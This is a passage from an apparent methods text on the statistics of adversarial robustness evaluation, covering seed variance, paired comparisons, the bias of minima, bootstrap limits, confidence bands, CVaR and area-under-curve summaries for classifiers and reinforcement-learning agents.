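An attack may aim at a harm that the score doesn't measure, as the attack on the robotic hands did, and the score can then rise with the budget. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked simulated vehicles trained to complete a task within safety limits, distorting the controller's observations to cause safety violations. In the DroneRun task, each step in which a drone leaves its corridor or exceeds a speed limit counts as one violation, and an episode has at most 300 steps.

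| DroneRun | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return (total task reward) | 1137 | 829.0 | 963.9 |
| Mean safety cost | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |

Between the smallest and the largest budget tested, the return recovers by 135 while the number of unsafe steps rises from about 9 to 256. $W$ computed from the return is −308, and the worst budget is 0.05, where the drone is safest under attack. The worst change in the safety cost is an increase of 256.14, at a budget of 0.20. The return is an even weaker warning sign in a simulated driving task, where it stays between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack, compared with 256.5 without an attack, while the average number of speeding steps rises from 0.01 to 11.93.

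A worst-case curve can't rise when the attacker is trying to lower the score on the vertical axis. This attacker was trying to raise the safety cost instead, so the return could rise. Carrying the return of 829.0 forward to the larger budget would give a valid upper limit on the worst-case return, but that return comes from a different attack than the one that caused 256 violations. $W$ must therefore be computed on the score that measures the harm.

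A total safety cost can still mislead if the attack ends episodes early. In DroneCircle, another of the tasks, the cost per step rises from 0.092 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.264 at 0.20, and the share of episodes that end early rises from 4% to 94%. At the larger budgets the total cost falls, because the drone has less time to break the rules. For example, 300 steps at a cost of 0.1 each add up to 30, while 50 steps at 0.26 add up to 13. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting the violation rate per step and the termination rate alongside the total. In their test on a real robot, they counted every step after the robot left the track and could no longer drive as a violation, so the score included that harm.

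## Means, variances and minima over seeds

Repeating a whole evaluation rarely gives the same worst-case degradation $W$ twice, even with the strongest attack available. Training starts from random weights, many attacks start from random points, and the test inputs are only a sample of those the system will receive. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation, but $W$ is the most negative of several measurements, so it tends to select the one that random variation has lowered most.

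### What each kind of repetition measures

A seed fixes the random choices in a program, so a run with a new seed shows how much those choices matter. An evaluator can repeat four things:

- Retraining the model with new seeds shows how much the result depends on the initial weights and the order of the training data. Claims about a training method need this.
- Rerunning the attack on the same model shows how much depends on luck in the search.
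- Testing on new inputs shows whether the result holds beyond the inputs already used.
- Repeating an agent's episodes, or a language model's answers, shows how much the score varies when everything else stays the same.

Attack seeds need different treatment from other seeds. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, a successful perturbation stays successful, and a real attacker would keep it. The evaluator should therefore take the worst result over attack seeds for each image, not the average. An agent's reward, however, varies from episode to episode, so the lowest of many single episodes may come from a weak attack and an unlucky start. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran every attack for 1,000 episodes and summarised the rewards before looking for the most harmful attack. They trained each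 agent with three seeds.

The cost of repeating the wrong thing can be calculated. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 small agents to pick up a red ball in a grid world, with 30 seeds for each of two architectures. Nobody attacked these agents, but the statistics are the same. He scored every agent on 64 maps, then replayed the saved weights three more times to see how much the score moved by chance. For $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ evaluations per map, the variance of the mean score is

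$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{n_s}\left[\sigma_s^2 + \frac{1}{n_m}\left(\sigma_{sm}^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_r}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between seeds, $\sigma_{sm}^2$ is the variance due to some seeds producing agents that do better on particular maps, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeats with the same agent and map. For the architecture without memory, these are 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313, with success measured from 0 to 1. The mean success of one agent evaluated once on all 64 maps then has a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. Evaluating that agent ten times only reduces this to 6.1, while training ten agents and evaluating each once reduces it to 2.4. Claims about new maps add a further variance term, $\sigma_{\text{map}}^2/n_m$, which neither approach reduces. With 64 maps, that term alone gives a margin of more than 7 points either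 side.

The main source of variation differs between studies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that evaluators usually quote. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three draws of training data with eight training seeds and found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs.

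A small spread between seeds doesn't necessarily mean a method works well. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a method that fails every time has little seed-to-seed variance. Likewise, there is no spread at an attack budget large enough to bring every model's accuracy to zero.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The table shows the changes in score for three invented seeds at three budgets. Its last column gives the worst change for each seed.

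| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | −2 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Seed 2 | −10 | −2 | −4 | −10 |
| Seed 3 | −4 | −3 | −9 | −9 |
| Mean | −5.33 | −5.00 | −5.67 | −9.67 |
| Standard deviation | 4.16 | 4.36 | 2.89 | 0.58 |

The standard deviation $s$ measures how far the results of individual seeds typically lie from their mean. More seeds improve the estimate but don't shrink it toward zero, because models trained with different seeds differ. It matters to someone who will train and deploy a single model. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ seeds, measures the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as $n$ grows. At budget 1 it is $4.16/\sqrt{3} = 2.40$.

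A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", gives the usual formula:

$$\bar X \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

$\bar X$ is the mean and $t$ is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in $s$. If the scores are roughly normal, intervals built this way contain the true mean in 95% of studies. With three seeds the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval at budget 1 runs from −15.7 to +5.0. This interval includes zero, so we can't rule out from these three runs that the attack does no harm on average.

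The $n$ in the standard error must count independent repeats. Andam and colleagues report that their own training method gets a reward of 2155 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, under the most harmful attack, with a standard deviation of 1463. If the 1,000 episodes were independent, the standard error would be about 46. If nearly all the spread came from differences between the three trained agents, the standard error would be about 845, and running more episodes would hardly reduce it.

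### Why clean and attacked scores should share seeds

A change in score is a difference between two uncertain numbers. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[S(b)-S(0)] = \operatorname{Var}[S(b)] + \operatorname{Var}[S(0)] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[S(b),S(0)].$$

The covariance is positive when seeds that give a high clean score also tend to give a high score under attack. Subtracting one score from the other for the same trained model then cancels some of the variation. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 3 for the clean score and 4 for the attacked score, and their correlation is 0.8. The change has a standard deviation of 2.4 if both scores come from the same models, and 5 if they come from different ones.

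*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measures the benefit in an economic simulation that learns tax policies, run with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the training objective. Under one objective, the basic income lowered wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.039. With pairing, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened it to between −0.097 and +0.018, which includes zero.

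If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the standard deviation instead of reducing it. With a correlation of −0.5 in the example above, the paired change would have a standard deviation of 6.1. The correlation could be negative if the seeds that produce the most accurate models also produce the most fragile ones. Pairing would still be right for a question about individual models, since a deployed model's loss is relative to its own clean performance.

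The two scores should share test inputs too. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% on the same 1,000 images, and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The drop is then the share of images that go from right to wrong, and its standard error is 0.7 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each score, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows a similar gain for language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

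### Ten models that differ only in their seeds

Pairing achieves little when the clean score hardly varies and the score under attack varies a great deal. Le and Cao (2026) found such a case in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small image classifiers on the MNIST digits, changing only the seed and stopping each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a verification program on the same 100 test images for each model, with a limit of five minutes per image, to try to prove that no change within a given $\ell_\infty$ budget could alter the model's answer.

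At a budget of 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between models. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points. Even if clean and certified accuracy were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the drop from one to the other would be less than 0.06 points smaller than that of certified accuracy, so the drop varies about as much as certified accuracy does.

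| Budget | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The spread is large partly because the curve is steep. The mean falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in the budget, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points could come from models that withstand budgets differing by only about 0.001, a seventh of the budget tested. An evaluator who picked 0.007 would see large differences between models that can withstand attacks of fairly similar size.

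Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. Those papers' largest improvements range from 2.0 to 9.9 points, all below 28.9. This is a good reason to demand repeated training runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements are due to chance. The ten models had ordinary training, while the papers mostly study methods designed to make models certifiable, and the results of those methods may vary less. The budget is also tiny for MNIST, where Risse and colleagues considered 0.3 reasonable. Some of the spread may come from how hard each network is to verify, because an image counts as uncertified if the program runs out of time, even if no attack could succeed.

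The results are less dramatic on a second data set, photographs of the surface of Mars that may or may not show frost, where standard deviations range from 4.9 to 11.8 points across six budgets. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves to see whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every budget, so some of these models are easier to certify than others. For the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31, which gives little reason to expect the best model on one half to stay ahead on the other.

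### Averaging first or taking the minimum first

The worst-case degradation for the three invented seeds depends on how their results are combined. Averaging over seeds at each budget and then taking the minimum gives −5.67. Taking the minimum for each seed and then averaging gives −9.67. The lowest of all nine values is −10. The minimum of the means can never be lower than the mean of the minima, for the same reason that the worst average over inputs can't be lower than the average of each input's worst result.

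If the seeds are training seeds and the measurements are accurate, the first two numbers give the expected loss for a company that trains one model and faces one of two kinds of attacker. An attacker who can study the model and pick the budget at which it is weakest causes an expected loss of 9.67 points. An attacker who must choose a budget without knowing which model the company trained can expect to cause a loss of only 5.67 points. The value of −10 is the worst result among the runs tested, and adding seeds can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

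This interpretation fails if evaluation noise causes the variation. Seed 1 may have lost 10 points at budget 2 only because its episodes there were unusually difficult, and the same model might do worst at budget 3 in a second test. An evaluator can check this by testing the saved models again. If each one does worst at the same budget as before, the differences between them are probably real.

The standard deviation of the minima is small, 0.58, because every seed has one similarly bad result. That result comes at a different budget each time, so we can't tell from these runs which budget to defend against. The interval around the mean of the minima, from −11.1 to −8.2, looks precise only because it leaves out this variation in budget.

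When the budgets are nested and the attack is strong, every seed has its worst change at the largest budget, so averaging over seeds first gives the same result as minimising over budgets first. The three invented seeds don't follow that pattern, so their budgets aren't nested, the attack is weak at some budgets, or the measurements are noisy.

### Why the minimum of noisy estimates exaggerates the loss

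Suppose the true change is −20 at each of ten budgets, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. Some errors will be positive and others negative, and the minimum selects the most negative. On average it comes out at about −24.6. The attack hasn't become any stronger. The expected shift, in standard deviations of a single measurement, depends on how many budgets there are:

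| Number of budgets | Expected shift of the minimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −1.16 |
| 10 | −1.54 |

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the general result for a maximum, and changing the signs gives it for a minimum. If each estimate is correct on average, their minimum is too low on average, unless every budget with the lowest true value also has the lowest estimate every time. Ten equally harmful budgets with independent noise can't meet that condition, because their estimates would always have to tie. A single budget that clearly does the most harm comes close to meeting it, so the shift is then small. For system A, whose changes are −2, −4, −6 and −50, errors of a few points would never alter which budget comes out worst. An upper limit that van Hasselt quotes works out at $\sqrt{k-1}$ standard deviations for $k$ equally noisy budgets, or 3 for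 ten budgets, whatever the shape of the errors.

In a typical evaluation, all the changes share one clean score, so an error in that score moves them together and doesn't affect which is lowest. Only noise in the attacked scores contributes to the shift. If those scores come from the same inputs, their errors are usually correlated, which reduces the shift. For normal errors, a correlation of 0.75 between budgets halves it.

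Adding seeds reduces the bias in the minimum only if the evaluator averages over seeds at each budget before taking the minimum. With nine seeds, the mean change at each budget in the example has a standard error of 1 point instead of 3, and the minimum of the ten means is too low by 1.5 points on average instead of 4.6. If the evaluator takes each seed's minimum first and then averages the minima, the result is still too low by 4.6 points on average, even with a thousand seeds. The minimum of ten independent normal values also has a standard deviation only 0.59 times that of a single value, so the minima look more reliable than the measurements behind them.

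### Estimating the loss on fresh seeds

An evaluator can choose the worst budget on one set of seeds and measure the loss at that budget on another. The errors that influenced the choice then don't affect the estimate. To use all the data, the evaluator can rotate the roles of the sets, as in cross-validation, and average the results.

Applied to the three invented seeds, leaving one out each time, the method works as follows:

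- Seeds 1 and 2 have their lowest mean, −6, at both budget 1 and budget 2. Seed 3 changes by −4 and −3 there, or −3.5 on average.
- Seeds 1 and 3 have their lowest mean at budgets 2 and 3, where seed 2 changes by −2 and −4. The average is −3.
- Seeds 2 and 3 have their lowest mean at budget 1, where seed 1 changes by −2.

The estimate is the mean of these three results, −2.83, which is half the minimum of the means. It may well be too mild, because when the first set of seeds leads to the wrong budget, the second set measures the loss at a budget where the true loss is smaller than the worst. van Hasselt proves that cross-validation can only err in this direction on average, and that its error can be larger than that of the simple minimum. Even with normal errors, no estimator is unbiased for every possible set of true values.

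In an experiment by Varma and Simon, a classifier's true error was 50%. The lowest error over a range of settings was 41.7%, while nested cross-validation gave 54.2%. Using both kinds of estimate can help, because on average one exaggerates the worst loss and the other understates it. If the two are close, selection has little effect. A gap like that between −5.67 and −2.83 means the evaluator needs more seeds.

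When theory already identifies the worst budget, the evaluator does not need to select one. For nested budgets and a strong attack, the evaluator can name the largest budget in advance and report the mean change there with an ordinary interval. Carrying the lowest score forward to larger budgets takes a minimum at every step, which reintroduces the bias if the scores are noisy.

### When the bootstrap fails

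A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends it for rewards, which are often skewed. It seems natural to resample the seeds a few thousand times, recompute the minimum over budgets each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

Fang and Santos (2014) show in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that, for estimates with normal errors in large samples, the bootstrap of a function of those estimates works if and only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The minimum of two means is differentiable when the means differ, because small changes don't affect which is lower. When the means are equal, the function has a kink, because a small change in either mean can change which is lower. The ordinary bootstrap then gives the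 wrong distribution however much data there is.

This happens because the bootstrap treats the observed means as the true means. If two budgets do equal harm, their measured means will still differ by chance, perhaps by one standard error, and every resample is drawn from data that contain that gap. Near ties cause a similar problem in samples of realistic size. An ordinary bootstrap of $W$ therefore suits system A but not system B, whose changes are −48, −49, −50 and −50. Having few seeds makes the problem worse, because three seeds allow only ten different resamples. In every resample of the three invented seeds, the mean of the minima falls between −10 and −9.

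Fang and Santos propose estimating the function's local behaviour separately and combining it with the bootstrap's estimate of the noise. For a minimum, this means choosing the budgets whose values are close enough to the lowest to count as tied, then taking the minimum of the resampled errors over those budgets.

A simpler method is to compute an interval for the mean change at every budget, making the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true means. With $k$ budgets, the Bonferroni correction gives each interval a 5%/$k$ chance of missing its true mean. Then, with at least 95% confidence, the true minimum lies between the lowest of the lower ends and the lowest of the upper ends. For example, if three budgets have mean changes of −20, −22 and −21, each with a standard error of 2 from many seeds, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.39. Each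 interval then extends 4.8 points either way, and the true minimum lies between −26.8 and −17.2. This method is cautious, but it remains valid when budgets are tied.

### A band for a whole classification curve

For a classifier tested on a random sample of inputs, one formula covers every budget at once. Let $F(\varepsilon)$ be the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation $r$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so that robust accuracy is $R(\varepsilon) = 1 - F(\varepsilon)$. $F$ is a cumulative distribution function. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the version measured on $N$ independent inputs, $\hat F$, can stray from the true one:

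$$P\Big(\sup_{\varepsilon}\big|\hat F(\varepsilon)-F(\varepsilon)\big| > t\Big) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

The left side is the probability that the largest gap anywhere on the curve exceeds $t$. Since $\hat R - R$ is just $F - \hat F$, the same limit holds for robust accuracy. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 inputs, $t$ is $\sqrt{3.689/2000} = 0.043$, so a band extending 4.3 points above and below the measured curve contains the whole true curve with at least 95% confidence. An ordinary 95% interval for a single budget, at 50% accuracy, would extend 3.1 points either way, so covering every budget adds only 1.2 points on each side. The band extends 1.4 points either way with 10,000 inputs and 13.6 with 100.

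The same argument applies to the changes in accuracy. If $r$ is set to infinity for inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, the share of inputs with $r \le \varepsilon$ is the share that the attack turns from right to wrong, which is the change in accuracy with its sign reversed. The measured changes at all budgets are then within 4.3 points of the true changes, as is the measured minimum of the true minimum. The evaluator can therefore pick the worst budget after seeing the curve without widening the band.

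This result depends on the inputs being independent. The jailbreak study by Ehghaghi and colleagues used 200 requests and ten seeds. One seed gives a band of 9.6 points. Treating all 2,000 trials as independent would shrink the band to 3.0 points, which is too narrow because a request that succeeds with one seed is more likely to succeed with another.

The band also applies only to one trained model and one attack. Retraining could produce a curve far outside it, as the ten MNIST models show. If a weak attack overstates the smallest successful perturbations, the band surrounds a curve that is too high, and adding test inputs narrows the band without correcting that error.

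### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, so it lies between the mean and the minimum. Suppose an agent earns 900 in 95 of 100 episodes, 500 in four and nothing in one. The mean is 875 and the minimum is 0. The CVaR at 5% is the average of the five lowest results, (4 × 500 + 0)/5 = 400.

Andam and colleagues report CVaR beside the minimum for agents that control simulated robots. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Their CVaR is an average over the most harmful attackers (about 23 of them at the 1% level), rather than over seeds or episodes. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that fails catastrophically under some attacks ranked first by both mean and median reward.

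On Walker2d, the choice of percentage changes the ranking:

| Method | Reward without attack | Lowest reward | CVaR up to 2% | CVaR from above 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis (their own) | 4627 | 2155 | higher | lower |
| SA-Reg | 6129 | 401 | lower | higher |

SA-Reg has a few very bad results but does better against most of the strong attackers. On the other two robots, Advis does better at every percentage from 1 to 10. Andam and colleagues recommend a small percentage when rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one when performance against a wider range of attacks matters.

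CVaR depends less on one unlucky measurement than the minimum does. If all 2,328 attackers were equally harmful and their measured rewards had independent normal errors, the minimum would be too low by about 3.5 standard deviations. Averaging the worst 23 results reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because chance still affects which results are among the worst.

However, CVaR over attackers depends on how many harmless attackers are in the pool. Adding 2,328 of them would turn the worst 2% into what used to be the worst 4%, and the agent would look more robust with no change in its behaviour. The minimum would stay the same. A real attacker who can find the most harmful configuration also has no reason to use the others. CVaR is more natural over training seeds or episodes, where chance decides the outcome and the percentage is a probability. This use needs many repeats, because the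 worst 10% of ten seeds is just the minimum.

### How many seeds

Reveron-Fonseca argues that no fixed number of seeds, such as ten, is right in general. With one evaluation per run, his comparison of two architectures needs 3 paired seeds to detect a true difference of 20 points in final success, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. If the score is instead whether an agent "acquired" the task according to a threshold rule, detecting a 10-point difference takes 93 seeds. Three evaluations per run reduce that to 46, because 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no score is evaluation noise. For final success, they reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36.

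His formula for the number of paired seeds is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference for one seed and $\delta$ is the true difference. It gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level. Two training methods whose certified robustness varied independently, as much as that of the ten MNIST models, would each need about 130 training runs to reveal a difference of 10 points. For a standard deviation of 5 points the answer is four, and at such small numbers the formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes that $V$ is known.

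With very few seeds, the confidence interval for the mean is wide in any case. By the $t$ formula, the 95% interval extends 9.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found a similar pattern when it trained its baseline methods with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. The half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, then narrowed only slightly as more seeds were added. In the hardest environments it was still about 30% at 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn anything useful.

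A few seeds can agree by chance. In two of the *CRAX* environments, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first runs happened to agree. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the scores fell into two separate groups, and the second appeared only with the tenth seed. By contrast, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that the standard deviation between training seeds of image generators was typically only 1.3% of the score, so five trained models are enough for a margin of about 1.1%.

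A pilot can show which of these cases applies. Reveron-Fonseca suggests training a few models, evaluating each one several times and estimating the sources of variation before choosing the design. For worst-case degradation, the pilot should include the budgets where the curve is steepest, because the spread in clean scores, or at a budget that breaks every model, gives almost no information about the spread at the budgets in between.

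## Other ways to summarise a robustness curve

The four invented systems, A, B, C and D, all have a worst-case degradation $W$ of −50, although they fail in very different ways. Most other summaries of a robustness curve give them different values, but these summaries don't all rank the systems in the same order because each measures something different.

### The area under the curve

The most common alternative is the area under the curve, divided by the width of the budget range so that the result has the same unit as the score. The trapezoid rule estimates it by joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines. With $b_0 = 0$ and $k$ nonzero budgets, the normalised area is

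$$\bar S = \frac{1}{b_k-b_0}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{S(b_j)+S(b_{j+1})}{2}\,(b_{j+1}-b_j).$$

For A, the average heights of the four strips are 89, 87, 85 and 62. They add up to 323, and dividing by the range of 4 gives 80.75.

| System | Scores at budgets 0 to 4 | Normalised area | Area divided by clean score | Area minus clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 88, 86, 84, 40 | 80.75 | 90% | −9.25 |
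| B | 90, 42, 41, 40, 40 | 47 | 52% | −43 |
| C | 90, 40, 85, 84, 83 | 73.9 | 82% | −16.1 |
| D | 60, 30, 20, 15, 10 | 25 | 42% | −35 |

The normalised area is the average score over the range, so it suits an operator who expects attacks of every strength equally often. Unlike $W$, it shows that A holds up over most of the range and B doesn't. But it hides C's dip, and an attacker who can choose budget 1 will keep C at 40 whatever its average. If C recovers only because the attacks at larger budgets were weak, correcting the curve lowers its area to 46.3, slightly below B's.

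The straight lines between measured scores are a guess. When the budgets are nested, the true curve between two tested budgets lies between their scores, so A's normalised area could be anywhere from 74.5 to 87 even if all five measurements are exact. With evenly spaced budgets and a falling curve, the width of this interval is the size of $W$ divided by the number of steps, here 50/4 = 12.5. Doubling the number of steps over the same range would halve the width.

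The area also depends on where the range of budgets ends, even if the curves are flat over the added budgets. Suppose the evaluator extends the tests to budget 8, and both A and B stay at 40. Their $W$ is still −50, but A's area falls to 60.4 and B's to 43.5. A's lead shrinks from 34 points to 17 because the two systems perform equally badly over half of the new range.

The scale of the budget axis can matter even more. For example, a language model might fail on 1% of independent attempts to make it answer a harmful request. Averaged over budgets from 1 to 10,000 attempts, it withstands 1% of requests if the axis is linear, because 90% of that range lies above 1,000 attempts, where it withstands almost none. The same curve averages 44% if the axis is logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in attempts taking up the same width.

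For a classifier, the area under the whole curve is the average size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image, which is 6.1/255 for the invented test set of ten images. The most robust image, at 20/255, contributes a third of that area. About 28% of the area lies beyond the standard budget of 8/255, so a defence could raise its area considerably by strengthening robustness on images that were already hard to attack.

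### Allowing for the clean score

A system with a high clean score tends to have a large area under its curve even if attacks harm it badly. To measure only the effect of the attack, evaluators can subtract the clean score or divide by it, but the choice can change the ranking. B loses 43 points on average and D loses 35, so D looks more robust after subtraction. But B keeps 52% of its clean score and D only 42%, so B looks more robust after division. This is the same choice as between absolute and relative loss, applied to the average instead of the worst case.

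Both corrections favour the classifier that always answers "cat", whose accuracy stays at chance level (10%) at every budget. Its area minus its clean score is zero, and its area divided by its clean score is 100%, which are the highest values possible under a true worst-case attack.

Subtracting chance performance avoids this. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure called ARA, which is the area between the accuracy curve and the accuracy of random guessing. The "cat" classifier then gets zero, the worst result. If chance is 10% for the four systems, their normalised areas above chance are 70.75 for A, 37 for B, 63.9 for C and 15 for D. Subtracting the same amount from each system leaves them in the same order as the ordinary area does. ARA does not separate the effect of the attack from clean performance,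 so it is suited to comparing how well systems work under attack, rather than how much performance they lose.

### A fixed scale or the agent's own clean score

Two reinforcement-learning benchmarks from 2026 both report a "normalised" area, but they divide by different things.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their surroundings from images and practise in imagined episodes. The tests use ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten movement and balance tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The attacker knows the agent's internals and changes every pixel by up to a given $\ell_\infty$ budget. Each of the five attacks targets a different part of the agent, such as its choice of action or its estimate of future reward, and has a one-step and a ten-step version. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

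The paper's "clean-normalized" area is divided by a constant, which is 1,000 for the Control Suite and 1 for MetaWorld, where the score is a success rate. The agents' average clean scores on the Control Suite range from 859 to 943, and those differences stay in the result. Under an attack on the agent's learned dynamics, for example, the standard Dreamer agent has an area of 0.402 and a variant called Dreamer-InfoNCE has 0.382. Dividing by their average clean scores instead gives 0.426 and 0.423, so nearly all of Dreamer's lead comes from its better performance without an attack. The constant is a sensible choice for comparing performance under attack, but the name "clean-normalized" suggests that the measure corrects for differences in clean performance, which it doesn't.

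Another complication is that the published averages include random noise as well as the five attacks. The table separates the noise from the attacks for two of the agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE.

| Area | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | InfoNCE, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | InfoNCE, Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Average of the five attacks | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.379 | 0.334 |
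| Published average of all six | 0.612 | 0.590 | 0.452 | 0.406 |
| Most harmful attack | 0.468 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.304 |

R2-Dreamer has the best published average on both benchmarks. On MetaWorld, its lead over Dreamer-InfoNCE is 0.022 with random noise included and 0.038 without it. An attacker would have no reason to use random noise or to rotate through five attacks, so the last row is closer to a worst case. That row still understates the worst case, because the most harmful attack differs between tasks. Of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the attack on the reward estimate was the most harmful in 32, and an attack that makes the agent's actions more random was the most harmful in 28.

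Zhang and colleagues also used areas to compare attacks that alter only some of the camera frames. They kept the same four budgets (0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) for each timing, which areas need to be comparable. On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer's average area was 0.581 when the attacker altered every frame, 0.771 for every second frame and 0.937 for every fourth. It was 0.749 when the attacker altered only the first half of the episode and 0.808 for only the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. This is plausible, but an agent that falls over early may also score badly for the rest of the episode even if its memory recovers.

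*RoAd-RL* divides the area under the curve by that of a clean run. The clean run doesn't depend on the attack budget, so this is the same as dividing by the clean score. The benchmark covers three standard agents (DQN, PPO and SAC) in a lunar landing game and a motorway driving simulation, with and without defences that filter the observations. It tests every combination at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 40 episodes for each of three seeds. The next table gives the results for undefended agents in the landing game. JSMA is an attack that changes only the most influential values in each observation.

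| Agent | Best reward in training | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

By this measure, PPO appears to be the most robust agent and to benefit from every attack. The paper warns that this is not genuine robustness, because PPO had barely learned the game and small disturbances sometimes helped it. A small denominator exaggerates changes in reward. If an agent's reward rises from 10 to 14, the ratio is 1.4, but the same gain from 270 gives only 1.01. Losses are exaggerated too. With a defence that clips unusual observations, for example, PPO's values are about −16.5.

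Dividing by the score from a clean run without the defence includes any performance lost to the defence itself. In the driving simulation, the undefended SAC agent scores 1.00 under all three attacks. Averaging its last three observations as a defence lowers this to between 0.53 and 0.55, so the defence does far more harm than the attacks. Dividing each defended agent's score by that of its own clean run would hide much of this harm.

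PPO in the driving simulation scores exactly 1.000 for all 21 combinations of attack and defence in the results table. An agent that ignored its observations would get the same score, like the classifier that always answers "cat". Since the area can be the same for such an agent and a robust one, a perfect value is a reason to check what the agent actually does.

### Giving larger budgets more weight

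The spacing of the budgets affects how much each one counts towards the area under a robustness curve. *RoAd-RL* uses budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. A plain average of the five scores gives each a weight of 20%. The trapezoid rule weights them 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, because the larger budgets are further apart.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, chose their weights openly. RORL is a method for training agents on a fixed set of recorded data. To compare it with two earlier methods, EDAC and SAC-10, they defined a "robust score", which is the plain average of the scores at $N$ budgets, and a weighted version for settings where larger disturbances matter more:

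$$\frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,S(b_i).$$

The smallest budget gets a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on, and the factor in front makes the weights add up to one. For budgets 1 to 4, the weights are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They reverse the order of A and C:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, budgets 1 to 4 | 74.5 | 40.75 | 73 | 18.75 |
| Weighted average | 67.2 | 40.4 | 79.4 | 15.5 |

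C now ranks first because its only bad score has the smallest weight. That ranking is reasonable if C actually recovers at larger budgets. But if the attacks at those budgets were weak, C ranks first because of its least reliable scores.

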